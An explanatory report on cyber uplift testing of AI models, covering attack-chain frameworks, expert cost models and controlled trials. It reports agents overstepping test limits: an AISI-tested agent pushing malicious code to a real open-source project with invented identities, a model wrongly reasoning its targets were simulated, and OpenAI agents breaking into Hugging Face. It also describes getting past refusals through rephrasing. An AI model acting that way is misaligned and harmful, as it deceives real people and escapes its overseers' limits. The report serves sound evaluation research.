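# Testing how far AI helps cyberattackers without harming real systems or people

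## What cyber uplift tests measure and why they can endanger outsiders

Cyber uplift tests measure how much an AI model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. AI developers, government institutes and specialist contractors run them, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and how heavily to guard it. To avoid attacking real targets, the testers build imitation computer systems with weaknesses in them, then let people, or AI models working alone, try to break in. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) recounts how several of these tests still reached real organisations and people in 2026, including tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

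### Uplift is a comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that "uplift" usually means a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI. Safety researchers tend to use the word with concern about who is becoming more capable, while researchers who study human performance don't associate it with any particular risk. The paper avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word alone doesn't specify how a study worked, what quantity it estimated or even the direction of the effect. Because the word alone is so ambiguous, "uplift" here means the improvement in success, speed or cost that an attacker gets from AI, compared with the same attacker using other available tools.

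Uplift is measured against what an attacker could do without AI, using search engines, manuals and other people's software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the common design: one group gets AI tools, and a control group gets basic internet access but no AI. The same logic applies to hacking. If a model explains a known weakness perfectly, but the first page of search results explains it just as well, the uplift is close to nil. Uplift also varies with the attacker's skill, because a model may help a beginner past an obstacle that an expert would barely have noticed.

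*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI can help attackers. "Capability uplift" gives more people the skill to launch sophisticated attacks, while "throughput uplift" increases the scale and speed of attacks. An experienced gang might get no capability uplift but a great deal of throughput uplift.

Two studies from the research institute RAND show that a model's ability to carry out an attack can differ widely from how much it helps a particular attacker. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had AI tools, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study commissioned by AISI. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder attacks, and most estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were not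 statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer on its own, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Their prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, yet the models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than US$20 in total.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the second study used newer models than the participants had. Part of the gap reflects a year's progress in the models. Some of it would remain even with identical models, because a solved challenge shows what a model can do when researchers set it up, and only a trial can show how much it helps a particular kind of person. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They infer this from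 the model's performance rather than from tests on novices. The inference is reasonable, and it becomes more reliable as the model does more of the work alone, because the outcome then depends less on the person.

### From single puzzles to whole attacks

Security specialists call the ordered stages of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to final effect, an attack chain or attack workflow. Rodriguez and colleagues use a well-known seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Suppose a gang wants a company's customer records. It first studies the company, its staff and its internet-facing systems (reconnaissance). It prepares malicious code to suit what it found (weaponisation) and gets the code to the company (delivery). A weakness in the company's systems lets the code run (exploitation), and the gang uses this brief access to set up lasting access (installation). It then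 creates a channel for sending commands to the compromised systems (command and control). Finally, it copies the records (actions on objectives).

A gang that gets stuck partway through an attack usually gains nothing. AI help therefore matters most at the stage where the gang would otherwise have given up, and a model that excels only at the easy stages may change little.

The simplest tests set one problem at a time instead of the full chain. This is usually a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 50 of these tasks from the contractor Pattern Labs to test an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each task, they gave the model an attacker's goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, then allowed it 30 turns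 of one command each. It found 11 of the 50 flags, including only one of the 12 in the hardest group. Those scores are long out of date, but the format is still in use, largely because it is easy to check whether the model found the flag. Anthropic has also tested its models in cyber competitions, where teams race to solve puzzles of this sort.

Single-puzzle tests leave out the work of connecting one task to the next. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular, a contractor whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic both use, argues that this matters because real operations chain many tasks together. Recent models had also already solved most of its single-task tests, including ones it had rated hard. Irregular responded with a scenario-based evaluation, in which a person or an AI agent must carry a multi-stage attack through a simulated setting. An agent is an AI model connected to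 tools that let it take many actions in pursuit of a goal, rather than answering and waiting for the next question as a chatbot does. The setting is often a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. The agent must find out for itself which machine matters and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

Of these designs, only trials with human participants, like RAND's, measure uplift directly, because only they include people working without AI. Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges measure what a model can do. Estimating uplift from those scores requires assuming that an attacker can get hold of the model, set it up, and recognise when it has gone wrong.

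A low score can reflect either a weak model or a weak test. To avoid a weak test, testers use elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or removed safeguards. They often switch off the most relevant safeguard, the cyber classifier, a filter that blocks harmful cyber requests in a public model. The RAND trial helps explain why. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them. Aguirre and colleagues were therefore measuring the models with their safeguards on, which is appropriate for ordinary users but less informative about attackers who have found a reliable way around the safeguards.

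### What hangs on the results

Developers test their own models, hire contractors such as Irregular to test them, and give outside institutes access. The UK government's AISI gets that access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

The findings have affected how companies release and train models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted organisations because it could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's internal tests indicated that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework. SecurityWeek reported that this finding, together with an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing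 platform Hugging Face, led the company to pause part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also says that it fits its safeguards to each model's capabilities, which requires knowing what those capabilities are.

Testers have good reason to fear underestimating a model, because a test that misses a dangerous ability may contribute to the model's release to the public. They are therefore always under pressure to try harder to draw out the model's abilities and to make tests more realistic, which can endanger outsiders.

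### Why realism puts outsiders at risk

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what had been common practice. The institute gave agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out the most that the models could do. Both choices make sense for the measurement, but they also remove barriers between the agent and outside systems and people.

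Tools matter because they turn a model's text into action. If a chatbot suggests attacking the wrong computer, a person still has to decide whether to follow the suggestion, whereas an agent's command runs without that check. Removing a cyber classifier creates a less obvious risk, because the filter that would block an attack on the practice target would also block the same attack on a stranger's computer, and the tester cannot easily remove one protection and keep the other. The model may also be less restrained than the public version. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Internet access leaves the practice network without a real boundary, so an agent that fails to find a way through the range can look for one on systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

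A test can reach outsiders even when its designers meant to keep it offline. OpenAI disclosed that in one of Irregular's tests, a misconfiguration left the environment connected to the internet, and that the invented target's name happened to match a real domain.

The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) identifies tests as higher-risk when models have code execution, tools, credentials or network access, or when testers have reduced or disabled the safeguards. Good elicitation involves nearly the same conditions, so the aim of measuring what a model can do conflicts with the aim of protecting outsiders. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk.

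It is less clear how much realism testers have to give up to be safe, but it may not be much. OpenAI now says that live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has turned off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. However, neither OpenAI's statement nor AISI's covers all evaluations. Some questions about attackers involve live services and live people, which a sealed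 test environment can only approximate.

### Telling simulated activity from real harm

Almost everything in a cyber test looks like a crime in the logs. An agent steals passwords, takes over machines and copies secret files, and if all of it happens inside a range then nobody has lost anything. What separates this from the real thing is a matter of three questions, which are this report's own device and not a legal test or a published standard:

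- Did the owner of the target consent?
- Did the effects stay inside the test?
- Did anyone deceive, or try to deceive, a real person?

Activity counts as simulated if the owner consented, the effects stayed inside the test environment and no real person was a target of deception. If any of these conditions fails, someone outside the test has been harmed or put at risk, though how seriously is a separate question. The conditions often fail together, but one can fail while the others hold. An employer may agree to a mock scam that deceives its own staff, even if nothing leaks out of the company. The owner of a rented server may agree to an attack whose traffic then slows down neighbouring machines.

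The list deliberately leaves out damage, because a test may avoid causing any by luck. AISI judged that in its own case the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

What counts as endangering outsiders also doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that takes its victim for part of the exercise may have done more than make a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in simulation and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A definition that relied on such reasoning would give inconsistent results. AISI (2026)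 similarly concludes that tests must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The answers to these questions also don't depend on what the testers had authorised. Rules of engagement, the written agreement on what a security test may touch, define what an agent is allowed to do, but they can have gaps. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or approval, but that omission did not make anyone the agents contacted a participant in the test.

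The hardest cases are those in which an agent contacts a real person but nothing breaks. In the most serious part of the AISI incident, an agent offered malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. By the three questions, this was still not simulated activity, because nobody running the project had consented, the agent left material on a public platform that AISI and the platform's operator had to remove, and the agent tried to deceive a real person with the invented identities.

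Now suppose that the agent had only sent the maintainer an honest question about how the software works, and had said that it was an AI in a test. The exchange would still fall just outside simulated activity, because the message would leave the test and take up ten minutes of a volunteer's time for an experiment they never agreed to join. This would be a very mild case, and many people would allow it because the message deceives nobody and damages nothing.

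## Choosing attack scenarios and finding where AI would matter

Cyber risk covers everything from an amateur's fake invoice to a state's sabotage of a power grid, which is too much for any test. Evaluators therefore pick a few specific attacks and identify the stages of each where AI help would change the outcome. These choices matter because a model can look harmless when it is tested on the wrong stage.

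### Narrowing the field

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, advises developers to start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers can identify these outcomes by studying past catastrophes, such as the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, or by asking experts. They then turn each outcome into a scenario that names the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques the attacker would use, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The Forum also advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources they assume the attacker has, because how much AI helps depends on these.

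In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), from the AI risk organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, chose scenarios more mechanically. They listed types of attacker, target and attack method, then combined them. They classified attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another or unlikely to benefit from AI, which left nine scenarios. Four of these form two pairs. The scenarios in each pair differ mainly in the size of the victim, so that the team could see whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger targets.

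Scenarios can be very specific. In one of the nine, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals the company's data, encrypts the company's copy and hopes for an average ransom of around $100,000.

The Forum's starting point favours rare catastrophes, while the one used by Murray and colleagues favours common crimes, so each list will miss much of what is on the other. Leaving out attacks that AI probably wouldn't help will probably make the average uplift across the remaining scenarios higher than the average across all cybercrime. The Forum also notes that the industry's own risk frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally include little about skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

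### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Google DeepMind's framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, assumes that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it makes the expensive parts of an attack cheap. The paper proposes tracking the cost of a fixed set of attacks as models improve, which it compares to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

To choose the attack scenarios, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. It prioritised attacks that were frequent, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, and selected seven types: phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), interception of messages between two parties, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws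 that nobody has yet disclosed or fixed.

Next, the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for an attacker. They drew a list of candidates from Mandiant's records and checked it by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage operation. Each expert estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage of two attacks without AI. The experts then reviewed each other's estimates. The team converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

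| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Preparing the malicious code was the most common bottleneck and took the largest share of resources. However, a single attack can greatly change the average dollar costs. Without SolarWinds, the average for the "actions on objectives" stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The paper is also not quite clear about which attacks the averages include. One line suggests that each stage's average includes only the attacks in which that stage was a bottleneck, but four of the seven shares are below the 10 per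 cent cut-off for a bottleneck, and the shares add up to about 100 per cent. They are more likely averages over all thirteen attacks.

The experts also estimated the cost of repeating an attack with detailed descriptions of what the attackers did and what worked. The original attackers had to find that out, so the survey may underestimate the cost of dead ends.

DeepMind then chose its 50 Pattern Labs tasks to cover the bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on avoiding detection and attribution, with a 40 per cent success rate, compared with 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often got small details of a command wrong, or kept retrying minor variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale, and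 argued that existing tests focused too much on exploiting vulnerabilities and too little on evasion and keeping access once inside.

The final step in the framework is a "cost differential score", which would express how much cheaper a model makes attacks. The paper doesn't report one. It gives success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, which are hard to convert into a cost. A 30 per cent success rate, for example, doesn't make a stage 30 per cent cheaper, because an attacker might rerun the model until it works, at almost no cost, or might spend more time checking bad answers than the good ones save.

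Defenders can still use the framework to decide which stages to worry about. If models are good at avoiding detection, a company has a reason to spend more on spotting intruders who are already inside its systems. Security teams that practise by imitating real attackers can add AI help at the stages where tests show it works. They can also judge a defence by how much effort and expense it adds back to an AI-assisted attack.

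Murray and colleagues later built on DeepMind's attack types, but found that these left out most of the steps in an attack. Phishing, for example, is only one step. With help from security experts, they worked out fuller attack sequences using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics".

### Hours and skill

Whether a stage is a bottleneck depends on what the attacker is short of. In an invented example, an attack has five stages, each of which requires some number of expert hours and a skill level from 0 to 10.

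| Stage | Expert hours | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 10 | 3 |
| Preparing tools | 20 | 4 |
| Finding a usable weakness | 80 | 5 |
| Moving through the network | 30 | 9 |
| Copying the data | 20 | 4 |

The attack takes 160 hours. Suppose one AI model cuts the time needed to study the target by 90 per cent. This saves only 9 hours, or 5.6 per cent of the total. A second model halves the time needed to find a weakness, which saves 40 hours, or 25 per cent. If the gang is short of time and has plenty of targets, the second model lets the same people carry out a third more attacks.

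Now suppose the gang has plenty of time but a skill level of only 6. It can't carry out the attack because it gets stuck moving through the network. The model that halves the time needed to find a weakness only gets the gang to the point of failure sooner. A third model that lowered the skill needed for the network stage from 9 to 6 would make the attack possible, even if it saved no time. Saving time at any stage shortens the attack, but the skill needed depends only on the hardest stage. Once the network stage falls below 5, making it even easier doesn't open the attack to anyone new, because finding a weakness is now the hardest part.

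In practice a gang can often hire the skill it lacks, so the two kinds of scarcity overlap. But DeepMind's survey assumed throughout that the attacker was as skilled as a median Google expert, so it shows where a competent attacker spends time but not where a beginner would give up.

### What tests of full autonomy can hide

A test that records only whether the AI finished the whole attack would give the second model in the example a zero, even though the model saves a quarter of an expert's time. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* says early tests had this "autonomy-first bias". When a human directs the operation, a model can help an attacker just by speeding up the stages that normally require a specialist. Irregular thinks this threatens what it calls attacker scarcity. It argues that a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert hackers today because there are few of them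 and they have more valuable targets, but that the company would lose this protection if expert work became cheap enough.

The logic is sound, but the article's evidence is thin. Irregular's example is a hard cryptography task called Spell Bound, of a kind that only experts could solve until recently. The article leaves out how long the task takes a person, what the model's attempt cost and how often it succeeded. Irregular also sells the sort of evaluation it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need more.

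Irregular's complaint about single-task tests is compatible with this one if the results of a multi-stage test also show how the model did at each stage and what happened when a person helped it past the stage where it got stuck.

### Whether attackers would use the help

Making a stage of an attack cheaper only matters if attackers take advantage of it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers too often treat a high test score as evidence of danger on its own, when a risk assessment also needs to estimate how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage would follow. To assess adoption, they consider whether the tool cuts costs, lets attackers reach many more victims, is easy to use and helps them get past defences. To assess damage, they consider who would use the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack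 possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails almost for free and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails clumsy on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, tests of how convincingly a model writes don't measure how much it would help these scammers.

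This is a useful correction, but counting attacks can't settle the question. AI could make each email more likely to work, or help criminals choose richer victims, without increasing the number of reports. The paper also acknowledges that adoption may just be slow.

For their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests that an attacker might put to a chatbot during an attack, such as fixing a script. They worded the requests neutrally, without revealing the malicious purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of them. When the purpose was explicit, compliance fell to between 64 and 81 per cent. GPT-4's answers to the neutral requests were correct 52 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33 per cent. The requests did not cover some stages of an attack, including initial access and movement between machines,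 and the grading relied partly on searching for expected words.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, though the scores alone might look alarming. Their reason was that a chatbot helped people who already had technical knowledge do familiar things somewhat faster. They also listed developments that would worry them more, including a far more accurate open model without safety training and readily available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack.

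Attackers do use AI. The 12,000 attempts in DeepMind's data span every stage of an attack, and the paper's examples are mostly routine tasks, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, writing scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. This is consistent with AI acting as an assistant, though we can't tell from the count how many attempts succeeded or would have succeeded without AI. By December 2025, Murray and colleagues, now including Swanda, were citing cases from that year in which AI had given attackers meaningful help. Neither source measures how much extra harm resulted.

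The "moderate" rating is out of date, at least for agents. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda could say that agents often took custom software and great skill to set up. In Sperisen and colleagues' later experiment at RAND, an off-the-shelf product did the job cheaply. The position paper lists ease of use and low cost among the drivers of adoption, so its method would give a higher rating today, which counts in the method's favour. There is still no good evidence on how many criminals have taken up these tools and how much more they steal as a result.

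### Turning test scores into expected losses

Murray and colleagues try to supply the missing link between test scores and harm. For each of their nine scenarios, they estimate:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team first estimated a baseline, in which attackers get no significant help from AI. For the small-company ransomware scenario, it started from an estimated 700 criminal groups or individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs target companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of that smaller group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. The team estimated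 that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. The central figures give 2,000 attempts a year, but both ranges are so wide that the true number could be many times higher or lower.

The chance of success comes from the tactics that the attack requires. The model treats each tactic as something that either works or fails, and the attack succeeds only if they all work. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic works given that the previous one did, and the model multiplies the answers:

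P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the successful tactics, and B is the AI's level on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark to serve as levels. They then asked experts, in effect, what each number in the model would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones.

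Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part. For each number, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario, covering ten numbers at five levels.

The last step combines the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so it never combines a pessimist's estimate of the number of gangs with an optimist's estimate of the damage.

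An example with invented numbers shows why the multiplication matters. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly loss is $100 million. If AI then raises the number of gangs by 20 per cent, the attempts per gang by 10 per cent and the chance of success by half, to 7.5 per cent, the loss nearly doubles to $198 million, although no factor rose by more than half.

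Human experts gave estimates for only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. When Claude answered the questions for the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was much larger than the increase based on Claude's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

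The modelled risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI scores available in October 2025, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, which is weak evidence against Irregular's expectation that cheaper attacks will mean many more of them. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers would still lack infrastructure and worry about getting caught.

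Some of the other results look doubtful. The estimated risk from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies fell with AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The biggest increase with the AI of the time was in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as good at personalising emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had questioned that assumption using real phishing figures. A language model may be repeating what many people have written about AI and phishing, in which case its estimate adds little new evidence.

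The results also can't confirm or refute DeepMind's ranking of the stages. Murray and colleagues found the most uplift in running malicious code, causing the final damage and gaining initial access, whereas DeepMind's survey ranked preparation and reconnaissance highest. But in the model, preparation and reconnaissance are sometimes certain to succeed, and any improvement in their quality counts under later stages.

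The model also has larger gaps. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, even though some of the scenarios depend on it. No hard data connects a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, so the whole calculation depends on the experts' judgement. For one of the numbers, one of the nine experts gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The model is more useful for locating disagreements, since a critic can point to a particular number and say why it should be different.

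Murray and colleagues would prefer direct evidence from controlled trials, but they point out that nobody can realistically run such a trial on a state's best hackers or on a model that doesn't exist yet.

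## Measuring uplift with human participants

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how much AI would help an attacker. A controlled trial can measure this if researchers can recruit participants who resemble the attacker.

Researchers compare a group that has AI with a group that doesn't, rather than testing each person both ways, because someone who has solved a challenge can't attempt it again as a beginner. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups will on average be alike in skill, patience and all other traits, including those nobody measured. A large difference in results is then probably due to the AI.

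When participants aren't randomly assigned to use AI, a difference in results may reflect who chose to use it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest on the Hack The Box training platform. About 73 per cent of the 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose which category to enter. A team that can connect an agent to a contest platform may be keener or more skilled than most, and might have beaten the average even without AI.

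*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice, who had an open-source hacking agent, with the 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier. The study lasted almost a year, which is useful for watching how a beginner learns. But it can't show what the AI added, because nobody knows how far that person would have got with a year of practice and no agent.

### Design choices

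Researchers can't recruit criminals or foreign intelligence officers, so they use students or security professionals as stand-ins. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in several fields, including cybersecurity, and found that the use of stand-ins was a common worry. A volunteer may lose interest within hours in a task that a criminal expecting a large payoff might pursue for weeks. Paying participants for success narrows this gap in motivation, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

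Whether to test novices or experts depends on the threat. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about biology, argues that uplift to experts matters more for the worst risks and comes before uplift to novices. The same could be true of sabotage by a state, though probably not of common fraud.

The uplift a study measures can depend on participants' skill with AI as well as their skill at hacking. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners with AI might show little uplift now but a good deal after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can test participants' AI skill at recruitment and balance it across groups, or train everyone first. If they train everyone, the study measures uplift for people who have learned to use the tool.

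The control group also determines what "uplift" means in a study. Some control groups get more than basic internet access, such as human experts or other software. Comparing people who have AI with people who have none measures the total effect of AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about how it compares with the best model already available. If every study compared new models only with the best available one, each might look like a small step while the total effect grew very large. One of the interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study with three groups can make both comparisons, but it needs 50% more participants than a study with two.

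Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult because anyone can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data.

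The AI may also change during the study. One researcher working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that the model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the old version. If some participants had used the model before the update and others after it, they would in effect have received different treatments. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version.

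Participants will know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Graders don't need to know which participants had it.

A trial's ability to detect uplift depends on its time limits and the difficulty of its tasks. If a task is so hard that everyone fails, or so easy that everyone succeeds, both groups will have the same completion rate however much the AI helped. Measuring partial progress can reveal differences that completion rates miss. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 participants, found that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the whole laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, but that the AI group probably got a little further through the intermediate steps. Getting a little further may be of no use to a real attacker, however, so partial progress is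 better evidence about how AI helps than about how much damage it would enable.

### RAND's trial of 157 people

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They divided participants by skill into novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had eight hours, and those with AI access used chatbots with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

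The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, each split into questions so the researchers could see where participants stopped.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither speed difference was statistically significant, nor were most of the trial's completion estimates. Aguirre and colleagues say there is "limited" evidence that novices gain more from AI than technical participants do.

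A lack of statistical significance doesn't mean AI had no effect. Suppose the four groups were equal in size, with about 39 people each, and AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30 to 48 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 18-point rise would run from about −3 to +39 points, so AI could have had no effect or could have more than doubled the completion rate. The 13-point gap between the two tiers would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 points.

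The speed figures leave out everyone who failed. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have been left out, and those people were probably slow. If so, the figures understate how much time AI saves.

Widespread failure on the harder chains still puts an upper limit on how much the chatbots of 2025 could help people like the participants finish a difficult attack in eight hours. If none of 78 people with AI complete a task, the true completion rate for people like them is probably below 4 per cent. The results are much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots could help someone who had a month.

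Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If they are right, AI may lead more people to attempt attacks and to persist for longer. A completion rate measured after one day would mostly not show these effects. They therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

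### The same challenges with agents

In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues had Claude Code solve the same challenges with two later models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and stepped in only when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues tested no novices, so their claim that non-experts can now solve these challenges assumes that a novice would install the tool, give it a sensible instruction, notice when it had hung and keep going. None of this sounds very difficult, and they note that a chatbot can help with installing the tool, though they concede that some non-technical people may still find installing it daunting.

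The agents' times and costs are harder to interpret because one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that attackers could build on old break-ins. It is also a reason to reset the target between runs, because otherwise the second model's score partly reflects the first model's work.

The follow-up also says that tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. The challenges used passive systems, and AI may be helping defenders too. "Within reach of novices" therefore describes attacks on unpatched machines that nobody is watching. These attacks are still serious because there are many such machines.

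### Other controlled studies

The closest university counterpart to RAND's trial is a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders to analyse malware. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to language models by 24 experts and 24 novices. AI roughly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand a program, bringing them to the level of experts, but hardly improved the experts' performance.

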